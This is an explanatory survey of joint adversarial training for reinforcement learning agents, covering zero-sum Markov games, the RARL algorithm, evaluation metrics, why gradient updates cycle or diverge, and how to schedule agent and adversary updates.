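# Joint adversarial training of reinforcement learning agents: balancing agent and adversary updates and avoiding training cycles

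## What is trained, and how the result is judged

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The program, called the *agent*, interacts in a loop with an environment. At each step it receives the environment's *state* (for a walking robot, the angles and speeds of its joints), picks an *action* (how hard to drive each motor) and gets back a number, the *reward* (say, the distance covered since the last step). The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions or probabilities of actions. In current work the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters to maximize the total reward over a whole run.

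Policies trained with reinforcement learning are often brittle. Many agents learn in a simulator, and no simulator matches the world exactly. The real floor may be slicker than the simulated one, a motor may be weaker, or a sensor may drift. Joint adversarial training is one remedy. It adds a second learner, the adversary, which disturbs the agent during training and earns reward when the agent does badly. Both learn in the same run, each against the other's current or recent policy. In principle, an adversary that keeps finding the agent's weak points should force the agent to correct them. However, each learner is part of the other's environment, so the problem each one faces changes as the other learns.

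### From one learner to two

The formal model of the one-learner case is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action, a reward function $r$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent maximises its expected *return*,

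$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$.

Policy-gradient methods maximise this quantity directly. They run the current policy, record the states, actions and rewards, and move the parameters $\theta$ along a gradient estimate built from the terms $A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$. The factor $A_t$, the *advantage*, is how much better action $a_t$ did than the policy's average from state $s_t$. The update makes actions that did better than average more probable and those that did worse less probable. Two such methods common in this literature, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), are designed to limit how far a single update moves the policy.

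Adding an adversary turns the decision process into a two-player zero-sum Markov game. There are now two sets of actions, the next state depends on both players' choices, and whatever reward the agent receives, the adversary receives with the sign reversed. With $\nu$ for the adversary's policy and $b_t$ for its action, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\nu}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t,b_t)\Big].$$

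The inner part of the formula gives an agent policy's return against the adversary policy that hurts it most. The best agent policy is the one for which this worst-case return is highest.

Judging actions by their worst case instead of a midpoint estimate can change which one an agent chooses. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a small example in which one action leads to an outcome worth 10 with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and another leads to the same outcome with a probability of exactly 0.7. An agent that uses the midpoint estimate takes the uncertain action, which it values at 7.5 against 7 for the other. An agent that uses the worst case takes the action with the known probability, since the uncertain one might be worth only 6. More data about the average would not settle the disagreement, because the two agents use different criteria.

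Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that every discounted zero-sum game with finitely many states and actions has a *value*. The agent has a policy that guarantees it at least that much, the adversary has one that limits the agent to at most that much, and the order of the max and the min makes no difference. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) starts from an equilibrium guarantee that also requires finitely many states and actions, a condition that a robot with continuous joint angles does not meet.

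### What the adversary controls

An agent is robust only to particular disturbances, so it matters what the adversary can change. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) divides adversaries by whether they disturb the agent's observations or the environment's dynamics. A false observation doesn't change the environment itself, so it does harm only if it makes the agent act differently. A disturbance to the dynamics changes the next state directly, which affects the rest of the run.

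Some adversaries apply forces to the agent's body. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained adversaries to push on the foot of a simulated one-legged hopper, or on the torso and both feet of a two-legged "cheetah". An adversary could learn to exploit the agent's motion. When a cart balancing an upright pole was moving fast, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up even more to keep the pole from falling. The cart could easily have countered a push the other way by braking.

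An adversary can also alter the agent's actions. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020), the environment executes $a_t+\alpha b_t$, where $a_t$ is the agent's action, $b_t$ is the adversary's, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the adversary's strength. For example, a car would steer at a slightly different angle from the one its policy chose. This kind of adversary is easy to build because it needs no access to the simulator's internals.

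Observation adversaries falsify the state that the agent sees. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) uses the standard form, in which the adversary can shift each coordinate of the observed state by up to some $\epsilon$. The agent acts on this false state, but the perturbation does not alter the true one.

Other adversaries set the conditions of the run, such as gravity, friction or the speed of surrounding traffic. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022) treat the adversary this way in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, and warn that it may produce unsolvable tasks. In some problems the adversary is an opponent with moves of its own, as when one learner defends a computer network and another attacks it.

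The designer also has to decide whether the adversary sees the agent's action before choosing its own. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) assumes that it does. Garrido-Merchán explains that the agent gains nothing by randomising in this case, so a deterministic policy is enough, but that the best robust policy is in general random when the adversary must choose without seeing the action.

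### Best responses and equilibria

A *best response* is the policy that does best against one fixed opposing policy. When the adversary's policy is fixed, its behaviour is part of the environment, so the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process and can be trained with any standard algorithm. The same holds with the roles exchanged. Garrido-Merchán gives this as an exact result, and adds that every run in which both sides learn at once violates the assumption of a fixed opponent.

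At a *Nash equilibrium*, each policy is a best response to the other, so neither side gains by changing alone. Some games have an equilibrium only if the players choose at random. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins a point if the coins match, the other if they differ. For any fixed pair of choices, one player would gain by switching. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability.

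In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, the two sides are not symmetric. The leader commits to a policy, and the follower sees it and plays a best response. The leader chooses its policy with that response in mind. Huang and colleagues argue that this leader-follower structure is right for robust reinforcement learning because developers settle on a policy before a range of uncertain environments tests it. They define a Stackelberg solution as an agent policy whose worst return over the adversary's best responses to it is at least as high as the same quantity for every other agent policy. *Oracles & Followers* (2022) applies the same structure to the design of multi-agent systems in general, with the designer as the leader.

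The distinction hardly matters in a finite zero-sum game, because by Shapley's theorem the leader loses nothing by going first, provided it can commit to a mixture. Without a mixture, the leader can lose a great deal. A matching-pennies player who must commit to one visible choice scores −1 every round, but would score +1 by moving second. Neural-network policies have a similar problem. Vinitsky and colleagues note that the usual ones, which output an action or a simple distribution over actions, cannot represent a mixture of whole policies. Huang and colleagues add that return is not convex–concave in the networks' parameters, so the max–min and the min–max generally differ. The order of moves therefore matters for these policies, and in deployment the agent moves first.

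### The RARL algorithm

The idea of training a controller against a disturber comes from H-infinity control, a branch of control theory that designs controllers for the worst disturbance instead of the typical one. It treats modelling error as a disturbance too. For example, a pendulum heavier than its model moves like the modelled pendulum with an extra force acting on it. That force can depend strongly on the pendulum's motion, so random noise is a poor substitute for it.

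Morimoto and Doya (2005), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to learning. An actor outputs the control $u$, a disturber outputs a disturbance $w$, and a critic estimates future reward. The actor and disturber learn at the same time, each with its own learning rate. The method penalizes the disturbance, whereas later methods mostly cap it. The reward becomes $r(x,u)+c^2\lVert w\rVert^2$, where $x$ is the state. Because the disturber tries to reduce the total reward, the added term counts against any disturbance it applies. If the constant $c$ is too small, this penalty is so weak that the problem has no solution.

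In the 2000 conference version of the work, Morimoto and Doya trained a controller to swing up a 1 kg pendulum with a friction coefficient of 0.01, then tested it on a 3 kg pendulum with a coefficient of 0.3. It succeeded on the new pendulum, where a standard reinforcement learning controller failed, although the standard controller had needed fewer swings on the original. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) continues this line of work by setting a controller that minimises cost against an adversary that maximises it.

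Pinto and colleagues rebuilt the scheme with deep networks under the name robust adversarial reinforcement learning, or RARL. (They call the agent the *protagonist*.) The algorithm is short:

1. Draw random starting parameters for the agent's network and the adversary's.
2. Freeze the adversary. Run both policies together for a batch of trajectories, keep the states, the agent's actions and the agent's rewards, and use them to update the agent. Do this $N$ times, with a new batch each time.
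3. Freeze the agent as it now stands. Run both policies again, keep the states, the adversary's actions and the adversary's rewards (the agent's with the sign reversed), and update the adversary. Do this $M$ times.
4. Go back to step 2. After a set number of rounds, return both policies.

Because one side is always frozen, steps 2 and 3 are each an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and Pinto and colleagues could use an existing optimiser, TRPO, for both. They trained for 500 rounds on most tasks and 100 on the easy one, the pendulum on a cart. Each inner loop stops after a fixed number of updates, whether or not the side being trained has reached a best response. The agent also trains only against the latest adversary, and the procedure doesn't check whether it can still handle earlier ones.

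The two loop lengths set the *update ratio*, $M/N$, which is the number of adversary updates for each agent update. Garrido-Merchán argues that this ratio determines which game the learners are playing. It is a Stackelberg game with the agent as leader if the adversary trains to convergence between agent updates, and a simultaneous game if the two sides update at the same rate. The two games can have different solutions. With moderate values of $N$ and $M$, RARL is not exactly either one.

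*UACER* (2025) still uses the alternating scheme, training the adversary before the agent in each round. Pinto and colleagues recommend repeating the rounds until convergence, which assumes that training will converge.

### Four ways to score an agent

*Nominal return* is the agent's total reward in the unperturbed environment. It measures how much adversarial training reduces performance there, if at all. An agent with a high nominal return may still have no robustness to perturbations.

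*Return against the training adversary* is the number plotted on the training curve. It requires no separate evaluation, but it is a poor guide because it depends on both the agent and the adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that a high return may mean only that the adversary was weak, and a low one may mean only that the agent was weak. In RARL, the return also depends on when it is measured, since it should rise while the agent trains and fall while the adversary trains.

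A two-state game from Garrido-Merchán is small enough to check by hand. Play alternates between the states, and the discount factor is 0.9. In state 0, the agent and the adversary play matching pennies for one point. In state 1, the agent's first action earns 0 or 3 and its second earns 2 or −1, depending on the adversary's action. If the agent plays its first action 80 per cent of the time in both states and the adversary plays its first action 25 per cent of the time, the agent's return from state 0 is 6.71. This is higher than the value of the game, 4.74, which is the most that any agent can guarantee.

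This adversary is playing badly, so the agent's result does not contradict the theory. Against a best-responding adversary, the same agent averages −0.6 in state 0 and 0.4 in state 1, for a return of −1.26. An agent that plays each action half the time gets a return of 4.74 whatever the adversary does.

| Agent's policy | Return against the original adversary | Return against a best response |
|---|---|---|
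| First action 80% of the time | 6.71 | −1.26 |
| Each action half the time | 4.74 | 4.74 |

Comparing these two agents by the middle column alone would lead to choosing the wrong one. Vinitsky and colleagues avoided this mistake by choosing their training settings based on performance on separate validation tasks.

*Fresh-adversary return* is what a frozen agent earns against a new adversary trained against it. Training the new adversary directly attempts to find the inner minimum of the objective. Pinto and colleagues ran this test in 2017, and RARL agents performed better than conventionally trained ones, though the new adversaries were similar to those the RARL agents had trained with.

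A badly trained attacker can make an agent look more robust than it is. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) introduced a stronger attack on observations that sharply cut the reward of agents earlier work had presented as robust. Robustness can also depend on the random seed used in training. In *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020), new adversaries had little success against the agents from three random seeds that had hardened successfully, while agents that had not hardened stayed vulnerable.

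Andam and colleagues found that the attacker settings that worked best against one agent were often ineffective against another. They therefore used 2,328 learned attackers per agent, compared with the 30 to 200 typically used in earlier work. Apart from sampling error, an agent's return against a newly trained adversary is an upper bound on its true worst-case return, and the bound is loose if the search for strong adversaries was not thorough.

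To measure *return under changed physics*, the tester keeps the agent fixed and alters the simulator, usually its masses and friction, with no adversary present. Vinitsky and colleagues scaled both between 0.7 and 1.3 times their normal values for the hopper. For the cheetah and a four-legged "ant", they scaled mass between 0.5 and 1.5 times and friction between 0.1 and 0.9 times. This is the most relevant of the four numbers for anyone who wants to move a policy from a simulator to a real machine.

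Testing under changed physics can also disagree with the fresh-adversary test. RARL assumes that changed physics amounts to extra forces, and higher friction does resemble a force against the direction of motion. But an adversary that can only alter the agent's commands, and only by a limited amount, cannot reproduce every change in mass or friction, as Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge about theirs. An agent might therefore withstand every new adversary of the kind it trained with and still fall over on a slippery floor.

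## Why joint updates produce cycles or diverge

In some games, RARL's rounds could go on forever without converging. Suppose the agent wins at matching pennies when the coins match, and that it starts on tails while the adversary starts on heads. The agent's best response is to switch to heads. The adversary then switches to tails, the agent switches back to tails, and the adversary returns to heads, so both players are back where they began. Each switch turned a loss into a win for the player that made it, but the agent never became more robust, because either fixed choice loses to a best response. This is a *training cycle*, a repeating sequence of policies in which each beats the last while overall robustness stays the same.

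The players chase each other because no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. Vinitsky and colleagues describe a physical version, in which a robot walks east while an adversary blows wind at it from the north or the south. A robot that expects a north wind can simply push back against it, and that makes it vulnerable to a south wind. The adversary then gains by changing direction, and the robot by changing its push. Adding random noise to the adversary's force at each step barely helps, because a little noise leaves the wind predictable and a lot of it cancels out over a few steps. What the robot needs to prepare for is a steady wind whose direction it does not know in advance. That takes a mixture of whole policies, so the general problem is

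$$\max_{p}\;\min_{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p,\;\omega\sim q}\big[J(\theta,\omega)\big],$$

where $p$ and $q$ are probability distributions over the agent's parameters $\theta$ and the adversary's parameters $\omega$. Most robust reinforcement learning methods look for a single $\theta$ and a single $\omega$ instead, and such a pair need not exist.

### Gradient steps in a two-number game

Deep reinforcement learning doesn't jump from one best response to the next. It moves each policy a little at a time, which might seem gentle enough to let the players settle. The game $f(x,y)=xy$ shows that it isn't. The adversary sets $x$ and wants $f$ small, the agent sets $y$ and wants it large, and the only equilibrium is $x=y=0$. With step size $h$, simultaneous gradient steps are

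$$x'=x-hy,\qquad y'=y+hx.$$

Squaring and adding makes the cross terms cancel:

$$x'^2+y'^2=(1+h^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

The squared distance from the solution therefore grows by the same factor at every step, so the players spiral outward. A smaller $h$ slows the spiral but can't reverse it. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) explain this geometrically in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*. Infinitely small steps would carry the players round a circle, but a step of any finite length follows the tangent and ends outside it.

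RARL updates its players in turn. In the two-number game, $y$ responds to the new $x$, so $y'=y+hx'$. The quantity $x^2+y^2-hxy$ then stays constant. For $h$ below 2, the players therefore move around a fixed ellipse centred on the solution without converging to it.

*Extragradient* steps do converge. Each player first takes a trial step, then goes back to where it was and moves using the gradient measured at the trial point:

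$$x'=x-h(y+hx)=(1-h^2)x-hy,\qquad y'=y+h(x-hy)=(1-h^2)y+hx.$$

This multiplies the squared distance by $(1-h^2)^2+h^2=1-h^2+h^4$, which is less than 1 when $h<1$. Gidel, Berard and colleagues derived all three results in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), while studying image generators, which also train against an opponent. The table shows the results of running each rule for 100 steps from $x=1$, $y=0$ with $h=0.1$, which is about one and a half turns around the solution.

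| Update | Effect of one step on squared distance | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | multiplied by $1+h^2=1.01$ | 1.64 |
| Alternating | rises and falls around an ellipse | 1.02 |
| Extragradient | multiplied by $1-h^2+h^4=0.9901$ | 0.61 |

The trial step doubles the number of gradients to compute. *Optimistic* updates avoid this by reusing the previous gradient. They move by $2h$ times the current gradient minus $h$ times the previous one. In the same game, they also finish at a distance of 0.61.

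Ordinary momentum, which most neural-network optimisers use, does not make training converge on bilinear zero-sum games. *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Yu, 2019) gives the exact conditions under which each method converges. Gradient descent with momentum never converges when the players update simultaneously. When they take turns, it can converge, but only if at least one player's momentum is negative, so that each of that player's updates partly undoes the previous one.

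Giving the players different step sizes doesn't help either. If $x$ moves with step $a$ and $y$ with step $b$, simultaneous updates multiply the weighted squared distance $x^2/a+y^2/b$ by $1+ab$. Players with steps of 0.01 and 1 therefore spiral outward at the same rate as players who both use 0.1. Zhang and Yu call this a scaling symmetry. Slowing one player and speeding up the other by the same factor changes only the shape of the spiral, so in this game a slow agent and a fast adversary are no more stable than an evenly matched pair. Bailey and colleagues add that players who update simultaneously don't converge to the equilibrium even if their step sizes shrink over time. The number of updates each side gets is a separate choice and has different effects.

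### Penalties and entropy

The extragradient formula suggests another cure. Its only difference from the simultaneous rule is the factor $1-h^2$, which pulls each player slightly towards zero. A penalty on large values does the same thing directly. Suppose the game becomes

$$f(x,y)=xy+\tfrac{c}{2}x^2-\tfrac{c}{2}y^2,$$

so that each player pays for moving away from zero. Simultaneous steps now multiply the squared distance by $(1-hc)^2+h^2$, which is below 1 when $h<2c/(1+c^2)$. With $h=0.1$, a penalty of $c=0.01$ is too weak to stop the spiral. A penalty of $c=0.1$ gives exactly the extragradient factor, 0.9901.

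Penalizing only one player can also be enough for convergence. If only the adversary is penalized, simultaneous steps converge when $h$ is less than $c$. Morimoto and Doya likewise penalize only the disturber.

*The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) gives the general version of this argument. It takes the matrix that describes how each player's gradient changes with all the parameters and splits it into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part. A game with only the symmetric part behaves like ordinary optimisation of a single function. A game with only the antisymmetric part conserves a quantity, much as a planet's orbit conserves energy, so infinitely small steps cycle forever. For $xy$ the matrix is purely antisymmetric, and the penalty adds a symmetric part by putting $c$ on the diagonal. When both parts are present, strong rotation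 can still force very small steps. For example, replacing $xy$ with $10xy$ while keeping $c=0.5$ cuts the largest stable step from 0.8 to about 0.01.

Penalties have the drawback of moving the solution. The game $(x-1)(y-1)$ has its equilibrium at $(1,1)$, but with the same penalties and $c=0.1$ the players settle at about $(1.09, 0.89)$. Extragradient steps would take them to $(1,1)$.

In games where the players choose probabilities, entropy can do the work of the quadratic penalty. Entropy measures how random a policy is, and is highest when all actions are equally likely. Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, study the game

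$$\max_{\mu}\;\min_{\nu}\;\mu^{\top}A\nu+\tau H(\mu)-\tau H(\nu),$$

where $A$ is the table of payoffs, $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the two players' action probabilities, $H$ is entropy and $\tau$ sets its weight. For any $\tau$ above zero this game has exactly one equilibrium, in which each player chooses an action with probability proportional to $e^{u/\tau}$, where $u$ is the action's expected payoff to that player. A small change in the opponent's policy therefore causes a small change in the best response, whereas in plain matching pennies it can flip the best response from heads to tails.

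Cen and colleagues combined the entropy terms with extragradient and optimistic updates, and proved that the players' policies approach this equilibrium at a steady rate. With learning rate $\eta$, their distance from it, by a standard measure for probability distributions, shrinks by at least a factor of $1-\eta\tau$ per step. One test used random games with 100 actions per player, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.01$, which guarantees that the distance halves about every 700 steps. A larger $\tau$ speeds this up but moves the solution further from the original game's equilibrium. To get within $\varepsilon$ of that equilibrium, they set $\tau$ in proportion to $\varepsilon$, and the number of steps then grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon$. Similar guarantees hold for Markov games if each player can compute exactly how well its actions would do, which a robot learning from sampled runs can only estimate.

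### Transitive and cyclic games

Not every game makes its players cycle. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo et al., 2019) proves that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. In a *transitive* game, every player has a rating and the result of a match is the difference between the two ratings, so beating the latest opponent implies progress against all of them. In a *cyclic* game, every player's results average to zero over all possible opponents, so a gain against some must come with losses against others, as in rock-paper-scissors.

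The theorem requires both sides to choose from the same set of players, and a walking robot can't swap roles with the wind. An earlier work, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, has a version for agents and tasks that fits better. Adversaries can take the place of the tasks, which gives a *cross-play matrix*, a table in which every saved agent meets every saved adversary. Here is a made-up one, showing the agent's return:

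| | Adversary 1 | Adversary 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 8 | 2 |
| Agent B | 4 | 6 |

Both agents average 5. Adversary 2 is harder, since the agents average 4 against it and 6 against adversary 1. If these averages explained everything, both agents would score 6 against adversary 1 and 4 against adversary 2. Each actual score differs from this by 2. That difference is the cyclic part, and it arises because A does better against adversary 1 and B does better against adversary 2.

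The remainder is large enough here to cause a training cycle. When the agent plays A, the adversary chooses policy 2, which lowers the agent's return to 2. The agent then switches to B and gets 6, the adversary switches to policy 1 and lowers the return to 4, and the agent goes back to A and gets 8. Always playing B guarantees a return of 4, the most that either A or B can guarantee alone, while playing A a quarter of the time and B the rest guarantees an average of 5.

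A nonzero cyclic part doesn't always produce a cycle, because one agent may still be best against every adversary. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) criticizes the decomposition for tying the transitive part to an additive rating like those used in chess, since real games can have a clear ranking of players that additive ratings don't fit. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) gives an example, though a rare one, of a game with a perfectly consistent ranking for which a decomposition of this kind produces only cyclic components. A large cyclic part is therefore a reason to look for cycles in the table of results, but it doesn't prove that they exist.

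Trained game-playing programs can form cycles. In Go results analysed by Balduzzi and colleagues in 2018, one version of AlphaGo beat a second version in 70 per cent of games, the second won every game against a program called Zen, and Zen beat the first in 60 per cent. Chess-style ratings wrongly favoured the second AlphaGo over the first. *JiangJun* (2023) found similar cycles among successive versions of a program that learned Chinese chess by playing itself, mostly at middling skill levels. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of $2\times2$ Normal-Form Games* (2023) reports the same pattern for AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II. Its policies from the middle of training interacted more cyclically than those from the beginning or the end. One explanation is that early policies have obvious mistakes to correct and late ones have few weaknesses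 left, while policies in between can be competent in different ways.

### What neural networks add

The cures so far assume that a point where both players' gradients are zero is a solution, but with neural networks it may not be. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows this with the game $\theta^2\omega^2-\theta\omega$, in which the agent sets $\theta$ to maximise and the adversary sets $\omega$ to minimise. The equilibrium is at $(0,0)$, but both gradients are also zero wherever $\theta\omega=0.5$. At $\theta=0.5$, $\omega=1$, for example, the agent's gradient is zero because its payoff is at its minimum over $\theta$. The agent gets −0.25 there, although it could get 0 by moving to $\theta=0$.

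Kamalaruban and colleagues proved that, in the limit of very small steps, players starting with $\theta\omega$ above 0.5 end up stuck on this curve. Plain gradient and extragradient updates behave identically in that limit, so the trial step that solved the $xy$ game doesn't help. Choosing the steps with exact second derivatives doesn't get the players off the curve either.

Noise is another problem, because an agent estimates its gradient from a limited number of runs, and in a rotating game the error does not average out as it would in ordinary optimisation. If each gradient in the $xy$ game carries independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, an extragradient step reduces the squared distance by a fraction $h^2$ and the noise adds back about $2h^2\sigma^2$. The two effects balance at a squared distance of about $2\sigma^2$, however small the fixed step is. *On the Convergence of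 Stochastic Extragradient for Bilinear Games* (2021) derives an error bound that levels off above zero in the same way. The quadratic penalty's pull is proportional to $h$ instead of $h^2$, so the squared distance levels off near $h\sigma^2/c$, and smaller steps reduce it.

Neural networks can also forget how to play against older opponents, because the same parameters encode the response to every opponent and training against the newest one can overwrite what worked before. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) measured this using PPO agents that played ten-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against the latest copy of themselves and remembered the last three rounds. The experimenters saved policies throughout training, then played them all against each other, with 30 matches per pair.

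Each policy reliably beat only the policies saved just before it, whereas steady improvement would have meant beating all its predecessors. A map of the agents' behaviour over training showed them returning to styles of play they had abandoned, which the study calls cyclic catastrophic forgetting. The table of results comes from a single run, which the study describes as representative of many. The agents cycled even though PPO gave them a small entropy bonus with the usual weight of 0.01, so such a bonus does not guarantee that agents will avoid cycling, at least in a game designed to be highly cyclic.

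Playing against a broad sample of earlier policies reduced the forgetting. Physical control tasks may well be less cyclic than rock-paper-scissors. A cross-play matrix of saved agents and adversaries can show how cyclic a particular task is.

### Adding noise to find mixtures

Kamalaruban and colleagues tried to avoid false solutions by searching for the mixtures $p$ and $q$ instead of a single pair of policies. They used Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to every gradient step:

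$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+h\,\nabla_\theta J+\sqrt{2h}\,\epsilon\,\xi,$$

where $\xi$ is a draw from a standard normal distribution and $\epsilon$ sets the noise level. With the adversary fixed, a long run visits different parameter values in proportion to how well they do, so its path is a sample from a mixture. Each player takes several noisy steps against a frozen copy of the other, and then moves part of the way towards the average of the points it visited. In the $\theta^2\omega^2-\theta\omega$ game, players that start on the false solutions move towards the equilibrium on average.

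Experiments with the Langevin method covered eight simulated control tasks, with five random seeds each. The environment executed a blend of 90 per cent of the agent's action and 10 per cent of the adversary's. When tested after training under changed physics, the Langevin agents generally earned higher returns than agents trained with plain gradient or extragradient updates. They also balanced a pole on a cart, a task on which an earlier robust method had failed.

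It isn't clear that mixtures were responsible for this. The algorithm keeps one averaged set of parameters and lowers the noise as training goes on, so it ends with a single policy. Kamalaruban and colleagues present the method as a more stable way to train, not as a better kind of solution. They also applied Langevin noise to an agent trained without an adversary, and it was about as robust as, or more robust than, the agents trained against one with ordinary gradients. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the noise. The comparison was also slightly uneven, since they chose the best of 24 exploration settings for the Langevin method and the best of 6 for the others.

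### When the final policies converge

Older theory mostly gets around cycling by averaging the points the players visit. In the $xy$ game, players who update alternately circle the solution, so the average approaches it even though the players do not. Gidel and colleagues showed this in 2018, and *On the $O(1/T)$ Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves that after $T$ steps the error of the average is at most proportional to $1/T$ in a class of such games. Averaging fails for simultaneous updates because the spiral grows too fast. It is also less useful for neural networks, because the average of two networks' parameters does not behave like a mixture of the two policies. A designer who wants the mixture has to save the policies themselves.

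Recent work therefore focuses on *last-iterate* convergence, in which the players' current policies approach equilibrium. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) gives a general method for converting average-iterate guarantees into last-iterate ones in a large family of games, including two-player games with a finite table of payoffs. The error after $T$ rounds is at most proportional to $1/T$ if each player learns how all its actions would have done, and to $T^{-1/5}$ if each player sees only the result of the action it took.

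Markov games are harder because the value of an action depends on how both players will behave later. Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, studies two players who do not know the rules and see only the state, their own actions and their own rewards. Error is measured by the duality gap, the total the two players could gain by switching to best responses. Zhang proved that this gap falls at least as fast as $t^{-1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $t$ is the number of steps played. The best earlier result for the same setting was slightly worse than $t^{-1/9}$. Halving the bound takes about 16 times as many steps with the new method, compared with more than 500 times as many with the old one.

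Zhang's algorithm counters cycling with a regularisation term, much like the penalty in the $xy$ game. The term keeps every action's probability away from zero. The algorithm gradually weakens it so that the bias it causes disappears, and does so more slowly while estimates of future reward are still poor. Those estimates change slowly enough for the policies to keep up. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) studies the same question for players connected in a network.

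Zhang's guarantee applies to games with finitely many states and actions, where the expected time to reach any state is bounded whatever policies the players follow. A simulated hopper fails the first condition because its joint angles are continuous, and the second because a hopper that has learned to stand still never visits the states of a running one. The algorithm also stores separate action probabilities for each state, so an update in one state leaves the policy elsewhere unchanged. A neural network shares its parameters across all states, so an update for one state can also change the policy in others.

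## How often and how fast each side is updated

People who train neural-network policies try to prevent cycles by adjusting the training schedule. They choose how many updates each side makes before the other takes its turn, how large those updates are, how much data each update uses, and whether either learner is ever reset to random parameters.

### Simultaneous, alternating and nested schedules

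RARL alternates between blocks of $N$ agent updates and $M$ adversary updates. Schott and colleagues treat simultaneous training as the limiting case where both blocks contain a single update. Many implementations of simultaneous training compute both updates from the same batch of runs, which reduces the amount of simulation needed, but each learner's opponent changes after every update. Longer blocks keep the opponent fixed for longer, so each learner gets closer to a best response. Schott and colleagues cite an alternating method, ATLA, that made training more stable on several simulated robot tasks.

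In a nested schedule, the adversary trains to a best response before every agent update. The agent then takes only one small step, so it never fully optimizes against the latest adversary. When both sides instead train to convergence in turn, matching-pennies players cycle forever. The drawback of the nested schedule is that every agent step requires a complete training run for the adversary.

Training one adversary and then freezing it takes the least compute. Schott and colleagues consider this the schedule least likely to diverge, but the agent may learn to beat only that adversary. The adversary also becomes less effective as the agent's behaviour changes, because the new behaviour leads to states that did not occur in the adversary's training.

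### What happens at the extremes

Matching pennies shows why block length matters. Let $u$ be the agent's probability of playing heads minus its probability of playing tails, and let $v$ be the same quantity for the adversary. The agent's expected return is $uv$, its gradient with respect to $u$ is $v$, and the agent's return against a best response is $-|u|$. Against an adversary frozen on heads, an agent with a learning rate of 0.01 takes 200 updates to go from always playing tails to always playing heads. If both sides train in blocks that long, they reproduce the best-response cycle. At the same learning rate, a block of 10 updates changes $u$ by at most 0.1.

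With neural networks, long blocks also cause forgetting. Schott and colleagues warn that an agent trained too long against one frozen adversary overfits to it, loses its defences against earlier adversaries and begins to oscillate. If blocks are very short, the adversary changes before the agent has had time to learn a response.

The ratio $M/N$ of adversary updates to agent updates determines how closely the adversary tracks the agent. If the ratio is too low, the agent learns to beat an adversary that is still responding to an older version of it, and its training return can rise with no gain in robustness. If the ratio is high, the adversary stays close to a best response but uses most of the simulation steps. When every update needs a new batch of the same size, the agent learns from a fraction $N/(N+M)$ of the data, which is one fifth at a ratio of 4. Schott and colleagues report that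 practitioners typically give the adversary more updates than the agent.

Raising the adversary's learning rate has a similar effect to giving it more updates, as long as its gradient hardly changes between updates. When the gradient does change, one large step can overshoot, whereas extra updates recompute the gradient each time. A large step also magnifies the error in a noisy gradient estimate.

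Schott and colleagues also warn that training can become highly unstable if the adversary changes too rapidly. This is compatible with the usual practice of updating the adversary more often if the agent is slow, because a fast adversary that has caught up with a slow agent usually has little left to change. The agent faces a moving target when the adversary makes large changes without ever catching up. Even a fully trained adversary can sometimes change suddenly, as in matching pennies when $u$ crosses zero, so the agent's steps must be small enough to limit the damage.

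The amount of data per update affects how accurately each side follows its gradient. Four times as much data halves the typical error of the estimate, so very large batches add little accuracy for the extra data they need. With very small batches, the adversary may keep moving around its best response instead of settling there. Sharing a batch between the two sides also has a drawback, because the adversary then responds to the agent as it was before its latest update.

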